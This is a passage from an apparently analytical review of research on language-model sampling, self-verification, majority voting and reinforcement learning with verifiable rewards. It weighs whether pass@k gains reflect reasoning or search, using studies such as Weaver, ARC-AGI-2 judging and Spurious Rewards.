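Althoubi also describes earlier studies in which agreement was a poor guide to correctness. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Ding (2026) found that when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Bahuguna (2026) found that voting was less likely than a single sample to give a correct answer on 57% of these questions for one small model and 66% for another. Voting could still have raised the overall score, because it can lose at most two percentage points on a question with a 2% success rate but gain up to 40 on one with a 60% success rate.

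Giving more weight to answers that seem more confident didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting schemes, based on signals such as token probabilities and answer length, with eight models on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after he corrected for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. He used only eight samples per problem and didn't test picking the single most confident sample, which could in principle find a correct answer that appears only once.

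## Whether a model can recognise its own correct answers

One possible test of whether a score reflects reasoning or search is whether the model can pick out its own correct answers without a separate reward model. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand samples. By this test, the model has the skill if it can find that sample by itself, and was lucky if only an outside check can find it.

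A random typist would fail this test. But the test relies on the assumption that a model that can produce good answers can also recognise them, which is not always true.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's accuracy rises when it scores its own answers and the low-scoring ones drop out. Let f be the model that writes the answers and g the model that scores them. J(f) is the average accuracy of f, û_g(x, y) is the score that g gives to answer y on question x, and w turns a score into a weight. The reweighted model f[w(û_g)] gives each answer a probability proportional to f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)). The generation-verification gap is then

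gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

For self-verification, g and f are the same model. In most of the experiments, w is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so reweighting just means discarding the low-scoring answers.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, gets it right twice, and rates each answer from 1 to 10. Both correct answers and two of the eight wrong ones score at least 8. Keeping only those four raises accuracy from 20% to 50%, a gap of 30 points. The relative gap divides this by the 80 points accuracy could have risen, which gives 37.5%, and averages the result over questions. Song and colleagues added this version because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

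In this example, correct answers pass the filter four times as often as wrong ones, so filtering raises the odds that an answer is correct from 1:4 to 1:1. This is a gain of two bits, in the measure used earlier for search. If the model solved the question only once in a thousand tries, the same filter would raise its accuracy from 0.1% to 0.4%. Reaching even odds would then require a filter that passed correct answers about a thousand times as often as wrong ones, which is a gain of about ten bits. A model can therefore have a respectable average gap and still be unable to pick out its rare correct answers.

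### Model size and type of task

Song and colleagues tested 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on GSM8K. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and rated each answer once. The researchers compared several kinds of rating, including the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect" and a written assessment that ended in a score or a verdict. They also ran knock-out tournaments in which the model compared answers in pairs.

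The table gives the results for Qwen-1.5 with written assessments and a threshold of 8 out of 10.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 | 32.8 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 2.14 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 1.84 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 63.9 | 1.69 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 70.3 | 1.84 | 8.4 |
| 72 | 74.6 | 2.47 | 15.0 |

The relative gap mostly grows with model size, while the absolute gap levels off. Larger models may judge better, but their mistakes are also harder to spot. When Song and colleagues had models score each other's answers, the gap grew with the size of the model scoring and shrank with the size of the model answering.

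The gaps were small, with no form of self-rating raising any model's GSM8K accuracy by more than 7.8 points. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers asked the model to rate its answers. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, keeping the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" lowered accuracy by as much as 5.6 points, while the tournament raised it by 3.2. The failure of one self-rating method is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise its correct answers.

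On trivia questions, self-rating barely helped any model. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers by its own ratings changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it, so the check adds nothing. Filtering would also make little difference if a model gave almost the same answer every time, because there would be little to choose from. Neither explanation implies that the model's correct answers were lucky.

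Four-by-four Sudoku gave the opposite result for the largest models. Every row, column and two-by-two block must contain the digits 1 to 4, so a solution is easy to check. The largest Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and self-rating raised this to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from self-rating. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included examples of checking maths solutions but not Sudoku solutions, and that the smaller models couldn't reason well enough to make up for this.

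Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on the GSM8K answers that the models had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose at small k but fell at large k. It still fell at large k when a 72-billion-parameter model filtered the answers, but not when an answer key did. The researchers think the 7-billion-parameter model may have been unable to verify rare correct answers and so settled on wrong ones. If so, it lacked the skill on those questions by the proposed criterion.

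### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term "sharpening" for training that pushes a model towards the answers the model itself rates highest. Training on a model's own output can't add information that the model didn't already contain, but Huang and colleagues propose that sharpening brings out knowledge that is hard to reach by ordinary sampling. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be very hard.

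Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among ten endings, and after B, it always writes the same ending. The most likely complete answer starts with B and has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, starts with A and produces an answer with a probability of only 6%. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer if that answer has a probability above one half, but may miss it otherwise.

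A self-reward r(y | x) is any rating that the model gives to its own answer y on question x. A sharpened model has a high probability of returning the answer with the highest self-reward. The simplest choice for r is log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the original model's probability of writing the whole answer.

One way to sharpen a model is to draw N answers to each practice question, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and train the model to write it. The other uses reinforcement learning to maximise the self-reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is the log-probability, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

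π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. (Power sampling aims at a distribution of this kind without training.)

Sharpening still has to find the model's top-rated answer before it can make that answer more likely. For methods that learn only from the original model's samples, the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the original model's probability of giving the top-rated answer y* to prompt x. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the method needs about a thousand samples to find y*. The theory also doesn't guarantee that y* is correct. If the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, sharpening makes the model produce that wrong answer more often.

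Huang and colleagues tested whether the answers a model assigns higher probability are also better. They drew 50 answers per question from several small models and GPT-3.5, and chose the one whose full text had the highest probability. This beat a single random sample on every combination of model and task, and it often beat greedy decoding. Most gains levelled off after 10 or 20 samples. Some scores fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak to rate its answers well or because short answers are more probable and leave out the reasoning.

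The researchers then trained two models, each on its own most likely answers. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% on MATH relative to greedy decoding, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose combinations on which selection had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

The gains support the latent-reasoning reading, because the signal did not come from an answer key. But most of the gains came within 20 samples, so they probably involve answers the model already produced fairly often. Sharpening would also bring out memorised solutions.

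### Combining many weak verifiers

Other models can also check answers without an answer key. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combine 33 reward models and language-model judges into a system called Weaver. They define the "generation-verification gap" as pass@K minus the accuracy of the selected answers, so a large gap means that selection works badly. This is almost the opposite of how Song and colleagues use the term.

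Weaver turns each verifier's score into a yes or no and drops the verifiers that seem least reliable. Suppose one of the remaining verifiers accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its approval doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If ten such verifiers made independent mistakes and all approved an answer, the odds would rise by a factor of 1,024, so an answer that started with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct would now have about an even chance. In practice, verifiers share biases on hard questions, so each new one adds less evidence.

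To weight the verifiers, Weaver estimates how accurate each one is, mainly from how often they agree. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, given whether an answer is correct. Weaver also uses known answers for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the samples are right.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer. The two MMLU sets are multiple-choice, like GPQA Diamond.

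| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Self-verification | 78.1 | 43.1 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| Oracle | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

On average, Weaver recovered about 82% of the gain that an oracle would give, and majority voting recovered 16%. Self-verification recovered none. By the criterion, Llama gets no credit for the extra correct answers among its samples, because other models had to pick them out.

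One possible reason for the failure is that the model checks an answer by solving the question again. If it makes the same mistake the second time, it will approve the wrong answer and reject the right one. Such a check favours whatever answer the model gives most often, much like majority voting. To do better, the check has to use something in the written solution that the model didn't take into account when answering.

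Weaver's success shows that users often don't need an answer key, but its verifiers add outside knowledge. On a multiple-choice question, a verifier can use that knowledge to pick the right option without evaluating the reasoning. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe fitting separate versions of Weaver to questions of different difficulty, grouped by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect samples. That grouping requires the answers, so any score that uses it depends on an oracle. Weaver also performed poorly on very hard problem sets such as AIMO 2024, where few samples were correct.

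### Land's judges on ARC-AGI-2

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system in which a newer model judges candidates that are mostly its own. The system generates up to 29 candidates per test grid. Eight come from prompts that present the puzzle as text, ten from prompts that show it as an image, and eleven from programs that a model writes. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of the 29, Gemini 3 produces seven and Claude Opus 4.5 produces one. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system skips the rest.

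Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates together, including their written reasoning and any program logs, and picks a first and second choice. A judge can combine parts of several candidates into a new answer. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the system submits the two answers with the most points.

The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle, while the next-best entry scored 54.2%. Land could analyse the judges' choices only on the public evaluation set, which has 167 test grids.

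| Method of selection | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| Two most common answers | 120 |
| Judges choosing among the candidates | 127 |
| Judges, with new answers allowed | 128 |
| Oracle choosing among the candidates | 144 |

The judges picked a correct candidate on 127 of the 144 grids that had one. This includes easy grids on which the first eight candidates agreed. On the harder grids, which used all 29 candidates, they succeeded on 91 of 108. But voting alone would have solved 120 of the 144 grids. The judges solved 7 of the 24 that an oracle would have solved but voting would have missed, and in all seven the correct answer was in the minority.

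In one case, twelve candidates gave the same wrong grid, eight gave another, and only one was correct. The judges found that the candidates agreed on the main rule, stamping a pattern at marked places, but differed on what to do at the edge of the grid. The judges used the two allowed guesses to cover both possibilities. This required identifying where the uncertainty lay, which isn't quite the same as recognising the correct candidate.

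The judges failed when a test grid introduced something the examples didn't explain. In one puzzle, water flows downwards in every example, but the second test grid has walls in its way. Some candidates handled the walls correctly, and a judge rejected them as outliers. Land had also tried a judge that scored each candidate on whether its reasoning was logical. It worked poorly because a candidate's reasoning can follow consistently from a rule that fits the examples and still give the wrong answer for the test grid.

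These results are better evidence for recognition than the self-checks of 2024 and 2025, but they come from a single run, on puzzles that Land had used to tune the system. He didn't test whether the judges would have done as well from the answer grids without the reasoning. Both the candidates and the judges could also check a proposed rule against the demonstration pairs, which most maths questions don't allow.

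Finding one correct answer among 29 is also much easier than finding one among thousands. With two guesses allowed, it takes just under four bits of information to find the correct answer among 29 candidates and ten bits to find it among 2,000. Land's judging prompts were already 30,000 to 80,000 tokens long, so a single prompt containing 2,000 candidates would take millions of tokens.

### Producing without understanding

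*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models can learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. If so, a model that fails to recognise its correct answers may still be skilled at producing them, which would count against the criterion.

The paper tests understanding in two ways. In the first, a model chooses the right answer from a set of candidates. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. The difference grew when the wrong options were subtle. On one summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were hard to tell from the right one. People did about equally well in both cases.

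In the second test, a model answers questions about its own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house. When asked about the story, it answered that they had sketched only one design.

These results don't show that the models were better at producing than at recognising. The hypothesis compares models with people, so it can hold even if a model recognises good answers more often than it writes them. The choosing test also used fixed sets of options, not a model's own samples. In the second test, the researchers assumed, without measuring it, that people could answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. The image experiments are even weaker evidence about the criterion, because one model drew the pictures and a different one interpreted them.

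The results show that a model can have one skill without another that usually accompanies it in people. Someone who can write a good summary can nearly always tell it from a bad one, so if they can't, that is good evidence that they wrote it by luck. The same failure was weaker evidence of luck in GPT-4. Newer models may be more consistent in writing good answers and recognising them, as the results from Land's judges suggest.

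### Recognition without skill

The criterion can also give credit where there is no skill. A four-by-four Sudoku with eight empty cells has 65,536 possible fillings. A short program could fill the cells at random, check the rules, and recognise the correct solution every time. It would meet the criterion perfectly, though its guesses involve no reasoning. The largest Qwen-2's gain on Sudoku shows that it could check a grid fairly well, but is little evidence of how it filled one in.

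A defender of the criterion could answer that people solve puzzles this way too. Someone working on an anagram may guess at arrangements of the letters until a word appears. We'd still say that they can solve anagrams, because they produce the guesses and recognise the answer. By the same standard, a model that guesses and checks its own guesses can solve Sudoku.

If a model can recognise its own correct answers, it could do the filtering itself, which is a good reason to credit it with the result. The model could still have found those answers by search, because recognising a correct answer doesn't show whether it was reasoned or guessed.

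Recognising a correct answer is stronger evidence of reasoning when checking the answer is nearly as hard as finding it, as with a maths question whose answer is just a number. A researcher could also compare the model's choices with those of a checker that can't solve the problems, such as a much weaker model given the same samples. If both choose equally well, the correct answers were probably easy to spot. If the model does much better, it is using something the checker lacks, though that could be a memory of the solution.

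To be relevant to the dispute about sampling, the test would also have to use problems that the model solves about once in a thousand tries. Song and colleagues drew 128 samples per question, Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 100 in their main comparison, and Land used at most 29, so their results mostly concern answers that were much easier to find.

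## Comparisons of base models with their reinforcement-trained versions

A model that can't tell which of its answers are correct may still learn from the rare correct ones if training uses an answer key to identify them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works this way, so comparing a model before and after RLVR shows how training affected those rare correct answers. Researchers have used these comparisons to support two claims that are easy to confuse.

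One claim is that training cannot take a model beyond the problems the base model sometimes solves. The other is that the base model's samples show in advance which problems the trained model will solve reliably. Suppose a base model solves 70 of 100 problems at least once in 256 tries, and the trained model solves 30 of them every time. If all 30 are among the 70, the first claim holds, but the second holds only if someone could have used the base model's samples to identify those 30 before training.

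The bound must also specify a number of tries, because unlimited sampling would eventually solve every problem. Researchers can test whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails to solve in a few hundred or a few thousand tries.

### Learning from eight samples

In GRPO, an answer with reward r (1 or 0) gets the score

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

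Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, A is 2.65 for that answer and −0.38 for each wrong one. If four are correct, A is 1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

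If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8.

| Success rate | Signal on one visit | Signal at least once in 29 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | over 99.9% |

Yue and colleagues trained for up to 450 steps, with 128 problems per step from a set of 2,000, or about 29 visits per problem. The last column assumes that the success rate stays constant until the first success. In practice it changes, because every update also affects problems that gave no signal.

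This arithmetic makes a bound plausible but doesn't prove one, because what a model learns from problems it sometimes solves may help it with a problem it has never solved. All improvement on test problems comes from such transfer from other problems, since training never rewards answers to the test problems themselves.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a July 2026 paper by Todd Zhou of Harvard, adds that the obstacle is the small groups and not the goal of the training. If training could weigh every possible answer, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, a success rate p would become

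p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p),

where β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. For positive β, this is higher than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. With e^β = 1,000, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise to 50%. Real training never gets that far if it doesn't sample the rare success.

### A theorem about sampling

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a theory of when a base model is good enough for later methods to work. They define a "coverage profile", which differs from coverage in the sense of pass@k. Let y be an answer to prompt x drawn from some reference source π, and let π̂ be the model. The profile is

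Cov_N = Pr[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

the share of the reference source's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to write. A low value is good. Suppose the reference source always writes one particular correct solution to each problem. If the model writes that solution once in 50 tries on half the problems and once in 5,000 on the rest, the profile at N = 1,000 is 0.5.

They prove that when a perfect checker picks the best of about N samples, accuracy falls short of the reference source's by Cov_N, up to a constant factor. A low Cov_N is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of sampling to succeed.

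The theorem doesn't extend to reinforcement learning. For methods such as GRPO, *The Coverage Principle* says only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary", and cites Yue and colleagues. The evidence for a bound on training is therefore experimental.

The theory supports predictions about which version of a model will do best under repeated sampling, but not about which problems reinforcement learning will make reliable. In experiments on a toy graph-reasoning task, a model's fit to its training data kept improving while its coverage profile sometimes got worse, and at large N the profile predicted pass@N better than the fit did.

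### The crossover at large k

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on three kinds of task. For maths, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks from GSM8K to AIME 2024. For code, they tested two trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For maths problems with images, they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The code and image models had already received other training before RLVR, so for them "base model" means the version just before RLVR.

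The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 samples. Two models trained with other RLVR methods, Oat-Zero and DAPO, started nearly 30% ahead on AIME 2024, and their base models overtook them too. Wen and colleagues found no crossover on AIME when a judge model also had to approve the reasoning, so lucky guesses probably contribute to the maths results. But base models also overtook trained models on code, where guessing correctly is much harder.

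The trained models' answers are also less varied, which lowers their scores at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as varied as the base model's. This improved its scores slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap.

To see how the crossover develops, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others. The table gives scores in per cent.

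| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by about as much on the test problems as on the practice problems, so the improvement carried over to new problems, as the latent-reasoning reading predicts. Most of the later gain was specific to the practice problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the practice problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4 points.

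Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms. They used the base model's pass@256 as a stand-in for the best that training could achieve, and subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from it. By the scores in their table, the gap on the test problems ranged from 41.0 points for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax. They conclude that current methods are far from exploiting what the base model can do. Part of the gap may be impossible to close, though, because some of the base model's successes at k = 256 could be lucky guesses that training cannot turn into a reliable method.

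The same table weakens the claim that base models always win at large k. At k = 256, three of the six trained models matched or slightly beat the base model on the test problems, and all six beat it on MATH-500. The differences on the test problems are small enough to call a tie. The GRPO model in this comparison had trained for only 150 steps, and by step 450 it had fallen behind the base model on both sets. Whether RLVR shrinks coverage therefore seems to depend on how long training continues.

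### Overlap and perplexity

The trained model could solve problems that the base model can't even if its total is lower, so Yue and colleagues listed the solved problems for two of their comparisons. On AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in 1,024 samples. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those and one other.

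If the 19 AIME problems had been chosen at random from the 30, all of them would have been among the base model's 23 only about once in 6,000 times. But any two models tend to solve the same easy problems and fail the same hard ones, so although the overlap is consistent with the bound, it doesn't show that the trained model's solutions came from the base model's rare successes.

Yue and colleagues looked for such a link with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

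perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer y. They took two AIME problems, had the base and trained models write 16 answers to each, and computed how surprising the base model found them. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that training introduced no reasoning paths that weren't already in the base model.

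Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is a poor way to detect a single new idea because it averages over all tokens. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains one decisive step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That step adds about 0.014 to the average negative log-probability per token, which raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write that solution.

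Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, and its pass@k curve stayed above the base model's at every k. The base model's limits were therefore not due to its size. Distillation also gave the model much more outside help than RLVR, because it provides whole solutions to learn from, while RLVR provides one bit of feedback per answer.

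In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made a more closely matched comparison by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one by imitating written solutions and the other by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the imitation model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Imitation maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four.

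### Problems gained and lost

*The Invisible Leash?* sorts every question by whether each version of a model solved it at least once. Most of the maths comparisons used 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question, while some puzzles had up to 16,384 and OLMo-2-1B had only 256.

| Trained model | Both versions solved | Only the trained version | Only the earlier version | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
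| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equal. Chance could easily explain the difference for Phi4, OLMo and Kangheng, but it is an unlikely explanation for the other five models. The losses are clearest for the ProRL models, which had unusually long training.

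The trained model may still be able to solve a lost question, because 8,192 failures only suggest a success rate below about 0.04%. Likewise, the earlier model might have solved some of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained if it had been given more samples. For a fixed number of tries, these 48 questions are exceptions to the claim that a trained model solves only what the earlier model can, but they make up just 2% of everything the trained model solved.

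ProRL's results on Reasoning Gym show both effects. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the one-try score from 12% to 96%, and both versions reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a task about counting animals' legs, the one-try score rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 tries the earlier model solved 40% of the questions and the trained one only 30%.

Lucky guesses may inflate the number of problems that the earlier model solves and the trained model doesn't. The trained ProRL model's final answers were much less varied than the earlier model's, so it has fewer chances to hit the right number by accident in thousands of tries. *The Invisible Leash?* acknowledges that its checks often cover only the final answer, and that even rare false acceptances can matter with so many samples.

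Zhou's study, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, examines which problems a model can no longer solve after reinforcement training. It calls a problem a "boundary" problem if the base model solves it in less than 10% of samples but has more than a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples, which means a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%. It suggests that training on other problems makes the model more certain of its usual answers before it has sampled the rare correct ones often enough to reinforce them. On a set of 3,000 problems, models trained with GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems across three runs. A modified method that kept the model close to its base version on risky problems lost 91.

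These numbers are hard to trust. The paper reports that GRPO lost an average of 201 problems from the whole set, but 654 from the boundary group alone. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match figures from Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although the two papers describe different training schedules. Pass@256 fell by an average of only 0.8 points on the test problems. The explanation is plausible, but the study adds little evidence for it.

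### Forecasts for individual problems

A bound rules out some problems as sources of new successes, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining problems the model will learn to solve reliably, and pass@256 alone is a poor predictor of that. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved 69.1% of the test problems at least once in 256 tries, but after 450 training steps the trained model's pass@1 was 28.3%. Even if all the trained model's successes fell on problems that the base model had solved, its average success rate on those problems would be 41%, far below near-certain success.

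The base model's success rate on each problem should be a better guide, because problems with higher rates give more training signal. The published results support this only for groups of problems. On Minerva, Yue and colleagues found that training left fewer problems with low but non-zero success rates, such as 10% or 20%, and more with rates near 100% or at zero. Training therefore seems to have raised some low rates and reduced others to zero. But the results are shown as a histogram, which doesn't track individual problems, so one can't tell whether problems that started at 20% rose while those that started at 2% fell to zero.

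Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained models on mixtures of easy and hard problems. The easy ones improved much more, as the arithmetic of small groups would suggest. They propose a further reason, which is that RLVR changes the model's internal representations very little. The trained model behaves almost like a linear adjustment of the base model:

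f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x) · (θ − θ_0),

where f_0 is the base model's output, ∇f_0 is its gradient with respect to the parameters, and θ_0 and θ are the parameters before and after training. Problems that need new representations then improve slowly even when they do give a signal.

Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They first trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then used GRPO to reward correct labels. Further training on the common digits reduced pass@k. Training on the rare ones raised it at first, but later lowered it as the network forgot the common digits. They think this reconciles conflicting results on the bound, because a model may learn to solve new hard problems while forgetting how to solve old ones, and the total shows only the net change.

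*The Invisible Leash?* tracks individual questions and finds that trained models still solve 88% to 99% of those their earlier versions solved, where solving a question means getting it right at least once in many tries. If the earlier version solved a question, the trained model probably will too, but we can't predict from this which questions it will get right on the first try.

In a direct test, researchers would measure the base model's success rate on every problem, publish a forecast for each, train the model, and then draw fresh samples. The forecast would have to beat one based on a different model of similar strength. If the other model's success rates predicted the outcome equally well, the base model's samples would only have measured how hard each problem is. The researchers would also need several training runs, because which rare successes get a reward depends on luck. At a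 success rate of 1 in 1,000, a practice problem has only a 21% chance of giving any signal in 29 visits, so even someone who knew the base model perfectly could not predict which of these problems would improve.

### Gains from random rewards

Both claims assume that a model improves by learning from its correct samples. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to be rewarded as a right one. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

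Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4 points came from something already in the model or in the training procedure. *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With random rewards, the updates that raise a token's probability and those that lower it should cancel out on average. Wu and colleagues, who tested the Qwen models for memorised problems, explain why clipping upsets this balance.

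Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and the clipping limit is 20%. Clipping would stop further increases only above 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, but it still stops further decreases below 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Likely tokens therefore drift upwards, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so both can apply and the effect largely disappears.

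This result favours the view that the base model already had the ability, but it makes pass@1 gains weak evidence about reasoning. If rewarding random answers produces nearly three quarters of the gain, most of the improvement on this benchmark does not show whether the model can learn from rare correct solutions.

Some of the gain from reinforcement training may come from the base model's low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base model's accuracy on MATH-500, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, so part of the rise in pass@1 after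 training may also come from better-formatted answers. Formatting matters less at large k, where the base model has many chances to get it right.

### Memorised test problems in Qwen models

Wu and colleagues think random rewards improved the Qwen model's scores because it had already been trained on many MATH-500 problems with their solutions, and reinforcement training made it more likely to reproduce them. Memorization would also make the base model appear to limit what its trained version can solve, but for the wrong reason, because training can make a partly memorized solution reliable without any reasoning.

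The table shows the percentage of problems that models completed exactly when given the first 60% of each, for benchmarks that appear in studies of RLVR.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Three of the benchmarks on which Yue and colleagues tested Qwen models show clear signs of memorisation. Minerva does not, and the base model's nine-point lead there was among their clearest results. They also found the crossover with Llama-3.1-8B, which could complete the text of few or none of the problems. Memorisation therefore probably inflates some base models' scores without fully explaining the crossover. However, a model that cannot recite a problem may still have a vaguer memory of its solution.

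Random rewards brought no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic, and Wu and colleagues take this as support for the memory explanation. But their own account of clipping suggests another explanation. The model's tokens in ten-step calculations typically had a probability of about 0.5, and clipping has little effect at that probability. A model can be unsure of its next token because the calculation is hard, whether or not it has memorised anything else.

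When trained with correct rewards, the same model did better on the arithmetic than the best of 16 answers from its untrained version. Sixteen samples are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the other comparisons, so this result doesn't refute the bound. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B didn't beat its own best of 16.

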